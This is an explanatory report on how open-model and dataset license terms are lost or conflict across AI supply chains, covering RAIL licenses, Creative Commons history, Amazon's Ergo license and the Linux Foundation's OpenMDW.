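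Only 20.7% of the links from non-commercial datasets led to a non-commercial model, and only 6.7% of the links from non-commercial models led to a non-commercial application. Share-alike terms were retained in 3.9% of dataset-to-model links and 1.7% of model-to-application links. AI-specific licenses, which include OpenRAIL and Llama's, were retained in 0.4% of model-to-application links. Permissive licenses were retained far more often, at 82.8% and 91.9% for the two steps, and they replaced most of the lost terms.

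The researchers classed 17.5% of the dataset-to-model links and 35.5% of the model-to-application links as violations. They also built a prototype, LicenseRec, that looks for a license compatible with everything an application uses. It found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications and 78.0% of those in models. (The paper also reports that 14.2% of the conflicts in models were unresolvable, but the 78.0% figure would leave 22.0%.) These figures show only that a suitable license exists. A commercial product built on a model with a non-commercial license still needs a different model, whichever license the developer chooses for the product.

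### Multiplying the two steps

Multiplying the rates gives an estimate for the whole chain. For non-commercial datasets, 20.7% of links would lead to a model that keeps the terms, and 6.7% of those would lead to an application that also keeps them, which is about 1.4% of the original links. For share-alike terms, multiplying 3.9% by 1.7% gives about 0.07%, or 7 in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the two steps are independent, meaning that applications are no more likely to keep a share-alike model's terms if the model inherited its license from a dataset. But a laboratory that is careful about licenses may attract users who are careful too. The calculation also assumes that terms lost at the model stage are never restored later.

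In a later study, *Don't Trust the Label*, the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 complete chains from dataset through model to application and found a known license at all three points in 87,639 of them. Share-alike terms were present at the start of 15,678 chains and at the end of 739.

| License category | Kept from dataset to model (2025) | Kept from model to application (2025) | Product of the two | Measured from end to end (2026) |
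|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% | below 7%, counted together with no-derivatives licenses |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% | 0.07% | 4.7% |
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% | 76% | 95.1% |

The measured share-alike rate, 4.7%, is about 70 times the product, 0.07%. The samples differ, but part of the gap arises because a category can disappear at the model and reappear at the application by coincidence. For example, a developer may choose the Lesser GPL, which counts as share-alike, for reasons unrelated to the dataset. Some of the 739 chains therefore match even though nobody passed the terms on. The proportion of terms that were inherited probably lies between the two figures.

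The two studies disagree about where most of the loss occurs. In 2025 the researchers called the step from model to application the critical point of failure. In the later data, 86.4% of license categories were kept at that step and 65.4% at the step from dataset to model. The samples probably explain the difference. The later study covers only models that declare their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. AI-specific licenses dominate the 2025 violations, and many models under those licenses come from companies that don't disclose their data, so the later study leaves them out.

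Both studies found that AI-specific terms rarely reach applications, though the rate was 0.4% in the earlier study and 4.2% in the later one. StarCoder, a code-generation model under BigCode's license, is typical. Of the 321 applications that used it and had a known license, 314 had no AI-specific license.

### When a changed label is not a breach

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads a permissive label on an application. In 109,214 of the 128,568 violations, the model has an AI-specific license and the application has a permissive one. Without these cases, the rate would be 5.3%. When the researchers checked the same links against older license-compatibility tables, they got 3.2% with one from the European Commission and 1.1% with one from an earlier academic study. They say these rates are lower because the older tables don't cover AI-specific licenses.

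Yet Jewitt and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that an application must include the model's terms "even if the application's own code is under a different license". The greeting-card developer can therefore license the code under MIT and include the OpenRAIL-M terms for the model. Researchers who compare license categories can mistake this for a violation. The 86.4% is also harder to interpret because the right fix may be to add a file without changing the application's license.

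The data suggest that few developers add a copy of the model's license. ScanCode can find several licenses in one repository, so it should often have detected the copy if there was one. But AI-specific licenses made up only 995 of the 513,561 license entries for repositories, or 0.2%. Most applications with a permissive label evidently did not include the model's terms.

It is less clear whether they needed to. Applications usually load a model by giving its name to a software library, which downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs. The GitHub repository contains no copy of the model, and users get the weights from a page that displays the model's own license. A developer who publishes only such code has arguably redistributed nothing. This changes if the developer includes the weights in the download or runs the application as a public website, since OpenRAIL-M treats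 hosting as distribution. The search for code patterns doesn't distinguish between these situations, so 35.5% is best read as the share of links that need a closer look.

In their 2026 study of complete chains, Jewitt and colleagues say that they track labels, not legal status. Other automated counts should be read with at least as much caution. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports license conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains. Its rules treat an MIT-licensed application that uses an Apache-licensed model as a conflict, and that pair accounts for 15% of the conflicts between applications and models. Pairs in which one side has no license account for much of the rest.

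### Permissive labels without a license text

Permissive licenses provide a simpler test, because they require people only to pass on the license text and the notices that identify the copyright holder. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for these documents in 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application each had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. They ran ScanCode on each item's license, notice and README files, and counted a license text as present if at least 90% of it was there.

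| Item | Number examined | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Of the 462 datasets and models from the 15 organizations in the sample with the most Hugging Face followers, only 7 had both documents. Three came from Ai2, three from Intel and one from Microsoft. None of Google's 116 items or Meta's 133 had both.

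The researchers searched for files by name, which can miss a text in an unusual place. But in a check against full scans of 1,089 repositories, their method completely missed the licenses in only 6.4%, far too few to explain the result.

An owner who leaves the license text out of its own model violates no condition, so these figures don't mean that Google or Meta broke a license. The label still shows what the owner meant to allow, but the next person to reuse the model has to preserve a notice that doesn't exist. The researchers argue that reuse without the required documents may fall outside the license. An owner who applied the label would have trouble objecting to such reuse, but a different rights holder further up the chain might not.

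Even where the documents existed, most people failed to pass them on. Of 58 links from fully documented datasets to models, 16 preserved the dataset's copyright notice. Of 2,104 links from fully documented models to applications, 121 did, or 5.75%. The test matches only the notice's exact words, so it would miss a reworded credit. The result still matters for stricter licenses, because copying a notice takes almost no effort and takes away no freedom. If people drop even the notice, terms can't be disappearing mainly because people are unwilling to accept a burden.

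### From one model to the next

License terms last much better when someone turns one model into another than when someone builds an application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the license changed in 15% of 320,065 links between a model and its direct descendant. Training scripts probably help, since some fill in the license automatically, as the ones for Stable Diffusion did. A programmer building an application starts a separate repository and usually picks a software license for it.

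When the license did change, the direction was fairly consistent. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licenses to best match the observed changes, and 84% of the changes were from an earlier license to a later one. Gemma's license came first, followed by two Llama licenses and two from the OpenRAIL family. Gemma's terms required that every recipient get a copy of the agreement, yet its license changed most often to Apache or MIT, neither of which requires passing on that agreement or lists forbidden uses.

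*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) found a higher rate of change, 24% of 274,104 pairs. This includes changes in pairs where only one model had a license, and without those changes the rate falls to about 13%. The most common switch between two licenses was from Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial to Apache, with 11,001 cases, but 7,427 went the other way. Adding restrictions to an Apache model is generally lawful, while removing the NonCommercial condition from someone else's model is not, so a raw count of license changes mixes permitted choices with likely breaches.

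### Why terms disappear

Often there is no declared license to pass on. Of the 232,270 complete chains in the July 2026 study, 62.3% included at least one item without one. A few popular datasets cause most of these gaps. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of pictures for training vision models, has no declared license on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models linked to it do. Users can't tell from an Apache label on such a model what rights apply to the pictures.

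A label can also be too vague to follow. Hugging Face offers the entry "other" for licenses outside its list, and Stalnaker and colleagues examined 25 randomly selected models that used it. Ten had empty model cards and two had empty license files. An uploader known as TheBloke found "other" on a model derived from Llama 2, added the Llama 2 license and asked Hugging Face how to record both. The company had no official position.

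Some usage rules are not part of the license. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but their model cards don't mention it, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). A developer who finds the Apache license on the card has no reason to look for further rules, and the license does not require anyone to pass them on.

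Many developers also don't seem to think of a model as having its own license terms. Wang and colleagues read 337 discussions about licenses on the GitHub pages of applications that use AI models, and only six concerned compatibility with a model's license. Most of the discussions were requests to add or change a license. On the models' own pages, about a fifth of the discussions were questions about what the license allowed, so the people who did read the terms often found them unclear.

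Dropping the terms also has no immediate consequences. Hugging Face accepts the upload, the program runs, and the original owner will probably never notice. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull toward openness is stronger than fear of legal action. Their data show which licenses people replaced but not why, and carelessness would produce much the same pattern.

In the 2025 study, 25.3% of links from copyleft models led to copyleft applications, although only 6.3% of the licenses in the repositories were copyleft. For AI-specific licenses, the figures were 0.4% and 0.2%. Software developers have had decades to get used to the GPL and have tools that warn them about it, but this may explain only part of the difference, because the GPL also suits an application's code and OpenRAIL-M does not.

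### Required fields and automated checks

Toscano's proposal to make uploaders select a license is the simplest remedy. Hugging Face already asks for a license file but doesn't enforce that policy. But a required menu might replace missing licenses with wrong ones. In the July 2026 study, 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite license, so people readily supply a label without knowing what rights they have to the data.

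A platform could instead compare each upload's license with the licenses of the works it came from. If a model's card names a base model under OpenRAIL-M but gives its own license as MIT, the platform could ask the uploader where the use restrictions are. This requires a record of what each model was built from, and in August 2025 only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face named a base model. A field for the base model is therefore as important as one for the license.

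Software can predict some missing license information. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found more than half of the license fields empty. They trained a program to predict missing entries from each model's tags and its configuration file, which describes the model's structure. The predictions raised the number of license histories they could trace from 60,965 to 131,356, while the proportion of incompatible license patterns rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. The results suggest that missing entries hide many conflicts but don't greatly distort the conflict rate, though a program trained on declared licenses will tend to reproduce their patterns. A prediction could be a useful suggestion on an upload form, but it can't grant permission on the owner's behalf.

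Software companies use programs such as Black Duck to list every component and its license. These programs follow packages through registries, but Jewitt and colleagues found none that could trace a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. Two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record the whole chain in an "AI bill of materials", but no tool fills them in automatically yet. For owners who need more than a license label, the researchers recommend separate contracts or *gated access*, which requires people to request permission before downloading a model.

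A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. Wang and colleagues reported 60 apparent conflicts to the developers of active, widely used projects. By the time the study was published, developers had confirmed 11, rejected nine and left 40 unanswered. They had fixed eight of the 11, including four of the six that involved OpenRAIL or Llama licenses. Some developers evidently will correct a license once they know about a problem, but most of these reports arrived after the projects had been released. A check at upload would reach developers earlier, and the platform could hold back the model until they responded.

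## How licenses multiply and conflict

Even if every distributor passes on every license term, a developer who combines two works may find that their terms contradict each other. Two licenses are *compatible* if someone can lawfully combine works under them and distribute the result. Copyleft and share-alike licenses are usually incompatible with one another, because each requires the combined work to carry its own terms. When a movement writes many such licenses, its members have less material they can combine.

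### The arithmetic of combination

Suppose photographers have spread their pictures over *k* share-alike licenses, no two of them compatible, and the licenses' shares of all pictures are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ. An artist picks *n* pictures at random and blends them into a single image for publication. The chance that all *n* pictures carry license 1 is p₁ⁿ, the chance that they all carry license 2 is p₂ⁿ, and so on. Only one of these can happen at a time, so the chance that the artist can lawfully publish the blend is the sum:

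P = p₁ⁿ + p₂ⁿ + … + pₖⁿ

With four equally common licenses, the chance is 25% for two pictures and 6.25% for three.

| How the pictures are licensed | 2 pictures | 3 pictures | 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four share-alike licenses with 25% each | 25% | 6.25% | 0.0004% |
| One share-alike license with 70%, three with 10% each | 52% | 35% | 2.8% |
| One share-alike license with 99%, another with 1% | 98% | 97% | 90% |
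| Half permissive, the rest divided equally among four share-alike licenses | 81% | 60% | 3.3% |

The top two rows have the same number of licenses, but the chance for two pictures doubles when one license dominates. Moving people toward a common license therefore helps even if the others survive. Permissively licensed pictures also help, since the artist can combine them with pictures under any of the four. (If their share is q, the formula becomes the sum of (pᵢ + q)ⁿ minus (k − 1)qⁿ, because a selection of only permissive pictures would otherwise count k times.)

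If 1% of works carry a license that is incompatible with the others, only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs can't legally be combined. The share rises to about one in ten for combinations of ten works and almost two thirds for combinations of a hundred. Large software products often contain hundreds of components.

The formula overstates the trouble for people who take all their material from one site, where works tend to have the same license. It is more realistic for communities that grew up separately and later want to exchange material.

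### Fifty-eight open source licenses

Whoever writes a new license gets exactly the terms they want, but everyone else has to read it and work around it. The Open Source Initiative was happy to let the market decide until 2004, when, according to its *The License Proliferation Project*, some of its constituents asked it to clear out the licenses that hardly anyone used.

The Open Source Initiative set up a committee, which found that people meant different things by "license proliferation". Its *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ* (2006) explains that individuals and small companies mostly had trouble choosing a license. Larger companies complained that some licenses don't work together and that reading all the licenses in a single product took too long, a problem that making licenses compatible would not solve.

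The committee sorted 58 licenses into groups. Nine were popular or had strong communities. Another nine were redundant, including the Academic Free License, which later became surprisingly common for AI models. The largest group contained 24 licenses, such as those of Nokia, Ricoh and Sybase, that were too specific to their authors for anyone else to use. The committee considered many of these vanity licenses.

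The committee had planned to divide the licenses into recommended and non-recommended ones, but concluded that only the board could make that judgment. Galli (2006) reported in *Open-Source Licenses Get Categorized, Not Ranked* that the long-delayed document did not rank the licenses. Even the descriptive groups drew objections. Lawrence Rosen, the attorney who wrote the Open Software License, protested that his license had far more licensors than the CDDL, a Sun Microsystems license that the committee had put in the popular group. In *License Proliferation Dissatisfaction* (Rosen, 2007), he alleged that the CDDL was there because Sun's lawyer sat on the committee.

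The committee had a good reason to favor popular licenses, whatever the merits of Rosen's complaint. People have argued for years about what these licenses mean and have settled many of the questions, and a judge is likely to consider that shared understanding. A new license lacks this history, even if its wording is better.

The Open Source Initiative could refuse to approve new licenses, but it could not make anyone stop using a license. From 2005, its guidelines required new licenses to be clear, reusable and different from existing ones. The later concentration on the MIT and Apache licenses came mostly from programmers and companies choosing them.

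### Licenses that Creative Commons withdrew

Creative Commons had more control because it wrote its own licenses and owned the name, but it also started with too many, launching 11 in 2002, when attribution was still optional. Version 2.0 made attribution compulsory in 2004, which cut the number to the current six.

Creative Commons also wrote licenses for special needs. The Developing Nations license gave permission only to people in developing countries. The Sampling license allowed people to remix a work, even commercially, but not to share an unaltered copy. Creative Commons estimated that each accounted for 0.01% of its licenses and withdrew both in 2007. *Retiring standalone DevNations and one Sampling license* (2007) also gives reasons of principle: the Developing Nations license conflicted with the movement to make research free to readers everywhere, and a Creative Commons license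 should at least allow noncommercial sharing.

A variant called Sampling+ survived until 2011 because Freesound, a database of nearly 120,000 sounds, required it for every upload. Sampling+ prohibited almost all advertising and promotional use, which none of the six main licenses does, so nobody could include a Freesound sample in a work under any of them. It also allowed only "highly transformative" uses of part of a work, a test that is hard to apply to sounds such as a slamming door. Freesound's project leader, Bram de Jong, said in 2005 that "in retrospect we chose wrong", but the site took six more years to change its license.

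Creative Commons' *Celebrating Freesound 2.0, retiring Sampling+ licenses* (2011) accepts that niche licenses could in theory attract more creators, but objects that they divide the shared material into "incompatible pools" and make it harder to understand. Retiring a license only stops new people from choosing it on Creative Commons' site. Sounds already under Sampling+ kept that license unless the contributor agreed to change it, so Freesound had to ask each user for that agreement when they logged in to the new site.

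### From national versions to one text

Creative Commons also multiplied its licenses by country. Local lawyers translated them and adjusted the wording to national law, for example on warranty disclaimers or an author's *moral rights*, such as the right to object to a distorted version of a work. According to Creative Commons (2013), they adapted version 3.0 for more than 35 jurisdictions. If each jurisdiction adapted all six licenses, that made more than 200 texts for one version.

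These adaptations reassured local users but led people to expect a national version in every country, which Creative Commons could not provide. According to Creative Commons' *Version 4*, some institutions in countries without one distrusted the international text and waited for their own version, while others wrote incompatible licenses or gave up on open licensing.

A gap in the Creative Commons licenses caused similar trouble. European law gives people who invest in compiling a database a separate right over its contents. The international version 3.0 licenses did not mention this right, and the European versions required licensors to waive it. Some governments and data projects therefore avoided these licenses, and other organizations wrote competing ones. OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map, switched from a Creative Commons license to one of the competitors, the Open Database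 License, in 2012.

Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licenses, published in November 2013, uses a single text in all jurisdictions and covers database rights. If several people in turn adapt a share-alike work, the last user can meet everyone's terms by following the license on the latest adaptation. Creative Commons had never recognized an outside license as compatible with BY-SA 3.0, but for BY-SA 4.0 it recognized the Free Art License in 2014 and version 3 of the GPL in 2015. The GPL compatibility is one-way, so a programmer can adapt a BY-SA drawing for a GPL game, but an artist can't take GPL material and release it under BY-SA.

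Consolidation worked best for differences that few users cared about. Creative Commons did not redefine the much-criticized term "NonCommercial" in version 4.0, because it decided that the proposed changes would only create new uncertainties and disrupt the expectations of people who relied on the old wording.

### How Wikipedia changed its license

Wikipedia started in 2001, before Creative Commons had any licenses, and adopted the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), which the Free Software Foundation had written for software manuals. The license was awkward for an encyclopedia because anyone who printed a single article had to print the whole license with it. The GFDL has much the same purpose as BY-SA, but WIPO's *Wikimedia Licensing Policy Change* (2009) notes that the two are not interchangeable. Wikipedia's editors therefore could not merge their articles with texts from the growing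 number of BY-SA projects.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, didn't own the copyright in the articles, which belonged to a vast number of volunteers, many of them anonymous. But contributors had licensed their work under the GFDL "or any later version" published by the Free Software Foundation, so the Free Software Foundation could change the terms for everyone by issuing a new version.

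It did so on 3 November 2008, after negotiations with Wikimedia. *GFDL 1.3* (2008), in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, explains that the new version let wiki operators move their content to BY-SA until 1 August 2009. Material that people copied in from elsewhere after the new version appeared did not qualify, because otherwise somebody could have posted any GFDL manual on a wiki just to change its license.

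Wikimedia then held a vote, with 13,242 votes for the change (75.8%), 1,829 against and 2,391 with no opinion (Phoebe, *Licensing vote results announced, resolution passed*, 2009). All Wikimedia wikis had switched by 30 June, a month before the deadline. Erik Möller of the Wikimedia Foundation said that perhaps the most significant reason for the change was compatibility with other projects, according to Creative Commons' *Wikipedia CC BY-SA free culture win* (2009).

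The change depended on unusual conditions. Contributors had agreed in advance to later versions, and the Free Software Foundation was willing to let the best-known work under its documentation license move to another organization's license. The change also relicensed the contributions of the 1,829 people who voted against it and of everyone who never heard of the vote. A later-version clause thus requires a lot of trust in whoever writes the next version. Linus Torvalds and the other Linux developers did not give that trust. They have kept the kernel under version 2 of the GPL only, even after version 3 appeared in 2007.

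CreativeML Open RAIL-M has no later-version clause. If the RAIL Initiative published an improved version, tens of thousands of models would keep the old use restrictions unless their owners, including the developers of the base models, agreed to replace them.

### Seventy-seven clauses in seven licenses

Responsible-AI licenses multiplied within a few years of the first ones. A 2024 study by McDuff and colleagues examined seven: the BigScience license for BLOOM, the related BigCode license for StarCoder, the AI Pubs license for research papers, and the licenses for Llama 2, the Falcon language model, the robotics platform GRID and works from the research institute Ai2. The seven licenses contained 77 behavioral-use clauses. Two of the researchers independently labeled the subject of each clause, refined the labels and compared them with existing lists of AI harms. Many clauses were versions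 of the same rule, and combining them reduced the 77 to 22.

Almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most had one on privacy. Only some addressed medical or military uses. Falcon's list of restrictions was short, while the OpenRAIL and Ai2 lists were long. Most clauses prohibited a use outright, but a few allowed exceptions, such as medical advice under professional supervision.

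The licenses differ more in their wording than in the subjects they cover. McDuff and colleagues (2025) compare three rules on harassment. The BigScience license, which covers BLOOM, forbids users "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy for Llama forbids harassing, threatening or bullying people, as well as promoting or facilitating such acts. Google's policy for Gemma prohibited content that may harm people and gave bullying methods as an example. A food critic who used BLOOM to write a scathing review would arguably "disparage" the chef, but the other two rules don't contain that word. The drafters probably all wanted to prevent the same abuse, but a company that uses all three models needs legal advice on each text.

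People can compose their own RAIL license on a website, and their choices show which restrictions they want when they don't have to draft the clauses themselves. A user first chooses whether to allow research-only, open or proprietary use, and then whether the license covers a model, source code or an application. Ten clauses are mandatory, and the user can add any of 15 others.

McDuff and colleagues report that the most common clauses in the 308 licenses concerned deception, breaking the law and malware. The least common concerned activities with a risk of death or injury, and users seldom chose those on warfare either. Every license includes the mandatory clauses, so only the optional ones reflect users' preferences. The researchers think it was harder to imagine how a text generator could injure someone, and doubt that users considered death less serious than fake news. They expect more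 clauses on death and injury as robots become common. If their explanation is right, people restrict the misuse they can imagine when they publish, which may not be the most serious.

About half of the users customized the clauses. They tended to choose more restrictions for models than for source code, but nearly half of the licenses covered source code, where a conflict with the GPL is most likely.

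### Why prohibitions pile up

Two behavioral-use licenses rarely contradict each other. If one model's license forbids medical advice and another's forbids weapons research, a developer who merges the models can obey both licenses by avoiding both uses. McDuff and colleagues similarly say in the 2024 study that the resulting work will most likely have to comply with the stricter set of terms.

Share-alike licenses make it unlawful to publish some combinations of works, while behavioral-use licenses allow the combination but restrict how people can use it. Suppose a quarter of licenses forbid medical advice, and a hospital supplier builds a product from three models chosen at random. The chance that none of the three licenses forbids it is 0.75³, or 42%. For ten models, the chance is under 6%. The supplier also has to read every license's restrictions to find out whether any of them forbids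 medical advice.

Research institutes have had this problem with datasets. Ai2 first released Dolma, a large collection of training text, under a license of Ai2's own with behavioral-use clauses. It later switched Dolma to a permissive data license, which let it release its OLMo language models, trained on Dolma, under the Apache license.

Licenses can directly contradict each other when they require people to do something. Meta's license requires the name of any published model built with Llama to begin with "Llama". If another company adopted the same rule for its own model's name, nobody could publish a model built with both without breaking one of the licenses. Most other requirements to act can be combined as easily as prohibitions, because one text file can hold many notices.

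The GPL is the main exception, because it forbids distributors from adding restrictions. If a programmer merges GPL code with OpenRAIL code, OpenRAIL requires the merged program to carry use restrictions that the GPL forbids. The programmer can run the program privately but cannot lawfully distribute it. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that developers whose work depends on GPL components may be unable to choose OpenRAIL.

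The GPL and OpenRAIL terms conflict only if the code and the weights form one work. A GPL program and the separate file of OpenRAIL weights it loads may be more like two programs stored on the same disk, which the GPL permits. The question is unsettled for weights, so a cautious company may avoid the combination anyway.

### Amazon's Ergo license

Companies continue to write their own licenses. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a language model for programming that it described as "fully open-weights" (Amazon, 2026). Anyone can download it, modify it and sell products built with it, but under a new license that Amazon wrote for the model.

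*Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the main commercial condition on using the model. A company that offers Ergo to others through a hosted service needs a separate contract if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in twelve months. A software firm with revenue of $30 million can therefore use Ergo in its own support chat without a separate contract, but it needs one with Amazon to sell access to the model, however little those sales earn.

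The license also includes an acceptable-use policy with the usual bans on fraud and on attacking computer systems. It prohibits reconstructing the training data and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Versions with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face when Cornelißen wrote, a day after the release. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to the product's users for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. The license has no rule on whether developers may train other models on Ergo's output, and it specifies no governing law or court.

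A company that wants to offer several open-weight models has to apply a different test to each. Meta's condition depends on monthly users, Moonshot's on monthly users or monthly revenue, and Amazon's on annual revenue across the whole corporate group. A company can comply with all three, but its lawyers will have to recheck the figures as it grows.

### Whether an open license may limit use

The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software begins with the freedom to run a program "for any purpose". The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in 1998, similarly forbids licenses from banning use in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. OpenRAIL licenses fail both definitions because they prohibit certain uses.

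The Open Source Initiative extended the principle to AI in October 2024. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that people can use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also provide the weights, the code and either the training data or detailed information about that data. Muñoz Ferrandis and other RAIL advocates helped prompt the definition. According to McDuff and colleagues, the Initiative wrote it partly because behavioral-use licenses were spreading.

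A model can fail this definition because its developer withholds code or data, or because its license restricts use. Most Qwen models have an Apache license, which allows any use, but Alibaba has not released the data. A model published in full under OpenRAIL would still fail because of its license. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) concentrates on how missing code and data keep people from fully studying a model, but it also says that true Open Source AI allows all four freedoms "without restriction".

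Compatibility is a strong argument for the freedom to use a work for any purpose. If every programmer could add one forbidden use to a component, a product with hundreds of components might have hundreds of forbidden uses, and few people would know them all. Another argument is that someone has to decide what counts as a forbidden use. Even under the clause against breaking the law, one of the most common, a journalist who uses the model to criticize the government breaches the license wherever such criticism is a crime. OpenRAIL-M's ban on generating information for asylum procedures presumably targets governments that screen applicants automatically, but read literally, it could also cover a charity that helps refugees write their applications.

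In the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues argue for restrictions. They accept that governments can best deal with a technology in the long run, but they say laws take years while new models appear every month. Some limits also suit one model but would make little sense as general law. A translation system that gets many words wrong is fine for holiday use but dangerous for medical documents, and its developer knows this better than a legislator. They also argue that without a standard license, researchers who can't afford a custom contract would still have to choose between losing control of a model and withholding it, the choice that led to RAIL.

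That last argument is persuasive only for developers who would otherwise withhold their models. Some of the four adopters interviewed may have been in this position. DeepSeek and Google evidently were not, since they kept releasing models after dropping their behavioral-use clauses. The argument that legislation is slow has also weakened in Europe, where the AI Act has prohibited certain uses since February 2025, but it remains stronger in countries without comparable laws.

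A developer can also give advice without making it a license condition. Microsoft released its Phi models under an open source license and uses the documentation to ask users to consider high-risk uses carefully. This advice creates no license conflict when people combine Phi with other models, but users who ignore it do not breach the license.

Part of the dispute is about the word "open". In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues say they use the name OpenRAIL to distinguish these licenses from open source ones, and they present behavioral-use clauses as optional. The Open Source Initiative could accept this without changing its definition of open source. The name still matters commercially, because developers who see "open" on a model may assume they can use it for anything and never read the prohibitions.

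### The JSON license and the Hippocratic License

Programmers had already tried ethical restrictions in software licenses. In the early 2000s, Douglas Crockford, who popularized the data format JSON, released several programs under the MIT license with one added sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." It didn't define either word. Crockford liked to tell audiences that he had given IBM and its "minions" permission to use the software for evil after an IBM lawyer asked for an exception, because the company couldn't be sure what its customers would do.

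The sentence made work for people with harmless projects, and there is no sign that it ever stopped anyone from doing evil. The Debian operating system treated the license as non-free. In November 2016, the Apache Software Foundation prohibited it in new projects and gave existing ones until the following April to replace Crockford's Java library. Programmers then had to find or write substitutes for code that worked. The library's maintainers put it in the public domain in 2022.

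A more precise restriction might avoid the problems caused by the vague one in the JSON license. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke tried to write one in 2019, when many programmers were protesting US immigration authorities' use of their code. Her Hippocratic License tied the forbidden uses to international human rights standards. Version 3, from 2021, added optional modules on subjects such as mass surveillance and military activities, so authors could assemble a license much as they can on the RAIL website.

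The Open Source Initiative responded in 2019 that the Hippocratic License was not an open source license and asked Ehmke not to suggest otherwise. Better definitions did not resolve that objection, because the Open Source Definition forbids restrictions by field of use, however clearly they are written. Ehmke and her supporters later used the term "ethical source". Few projects adopted the license, and programmers who used it had to accept that Linux distributions and many companies would avoid their code.

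AI developers have been more willing than software distributors to accept restrictions on use. Hugging Face added OpenRAIL to its license menu, while Debian would have excluded software with the same terms from its main collection. This difference probably helped RAIL spread much further than the Hippocratic License, although Stable Diffusion's popularity contributed more.

### Common clauses or one permissive text

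RAIL advocates want to reduce the confusion by standardizing the clauses. Under what McDuff and colleagues call "standardized customization," developers choose restrictions from a shared list, and each restriction always has the same wording. The 15 optional clauses on the website still allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different sets for each type of license, but two licenses from the website are easy to compare because a reader only has to check which clauses each developer chose. The website also gives each license an identifier and records the template version, so people can later establish which text a developer used.

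Creative Commons reduced the reader's work much further, since most people can learn its four elements and six combinations. The RAIL website would come closer to this if it offered a few fixed sets of terms, such as one for medical models and one for robots, but its users would lose some of the freedom they evidently want.

The engineering association IEEE has published a standard for responsible-AI licenses, IEEE 2840. It sets out what drafters should consider, which could align their terminology. McDuff and colleagues expect the standard to make the licenses more coherent and their adoption easier to track. But two companies can follow it and still publish differently worded licenses, as happened with the national adaptations of Creative Commons licenses.

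The deeper problem is that the most influential drafters don't need this approach. The licenses for Llama, Gemma and Ergo came from large companies with their own lawyers, and the Llama and Ergo licenses include commercial conditions that a shared list of harms doesn't cover. The website mainly serves smaller teams. Unless the license for a widely used base model includes the common clauses, few developers will inherit them.

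The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW has no use restrictions, which removes conflicts over use. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* describes it as a single license for everything in a model release, including weights, code, data and documentation. The license gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. Users must keep the license text and the original notices, and they lose their rights if they start a patent lawsuit over the material. The developer places no conditions on what the model generates.

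OpenMDW adds another permissive license to a field that MIT and Apache already dominate. This causes fewer problems than adding a new share-alike license, because people can usually combine permissively licensed works freely. But the Free Software Foundation considers Apache 2.0 incompatible with version 2 of the GPL, partly because of Apache's patent termination clause, and the same objection could apply to OpenMDW's clause. Developers also can't use OpenMDW to remove restrictions from someone else's work, so a model derived from Llama remains subject to Meta's terms.

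On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, and Nvidia announced that it would use the license for future releases in four model families. Nvidia's previous license, the Open Model License (NVIDIA, 2025), required distributors to supply the agreement and a notice naming the company and the license. By the end of August, the OpenMDW project had found 48 groups of models under its license from 12 groups of publishers, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026). The count leaves out copies and converted versions, so it is more informative than a raw count of uploads. The adopters included the American developers Arcee AI and Poolside, but OpenMDW still depends heavily on Nvidia, which accounted for 30 of the 48 groups of models.

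Amazon also worked on the text of OpenMDW, as did Meta, IBM and Microsoft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025). Seventeen months later, Amazon released Ergo under its own license. Amazon sells access to Ergo through its cloud service, and OpenMDW would have let every rival cloud company do the same without a contract. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so a permissive license costs it much less.

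## The legal rights behind a license, and whether model weights have them

If a person ignores the conditions of the GPL, or of Amazon's license for Ergo, the owner may sue for copyright infringement, arguing that the person copied, adapted or distributed the work without permission. The owner can also sue for breach of contract, arguing that the person broke a promise.

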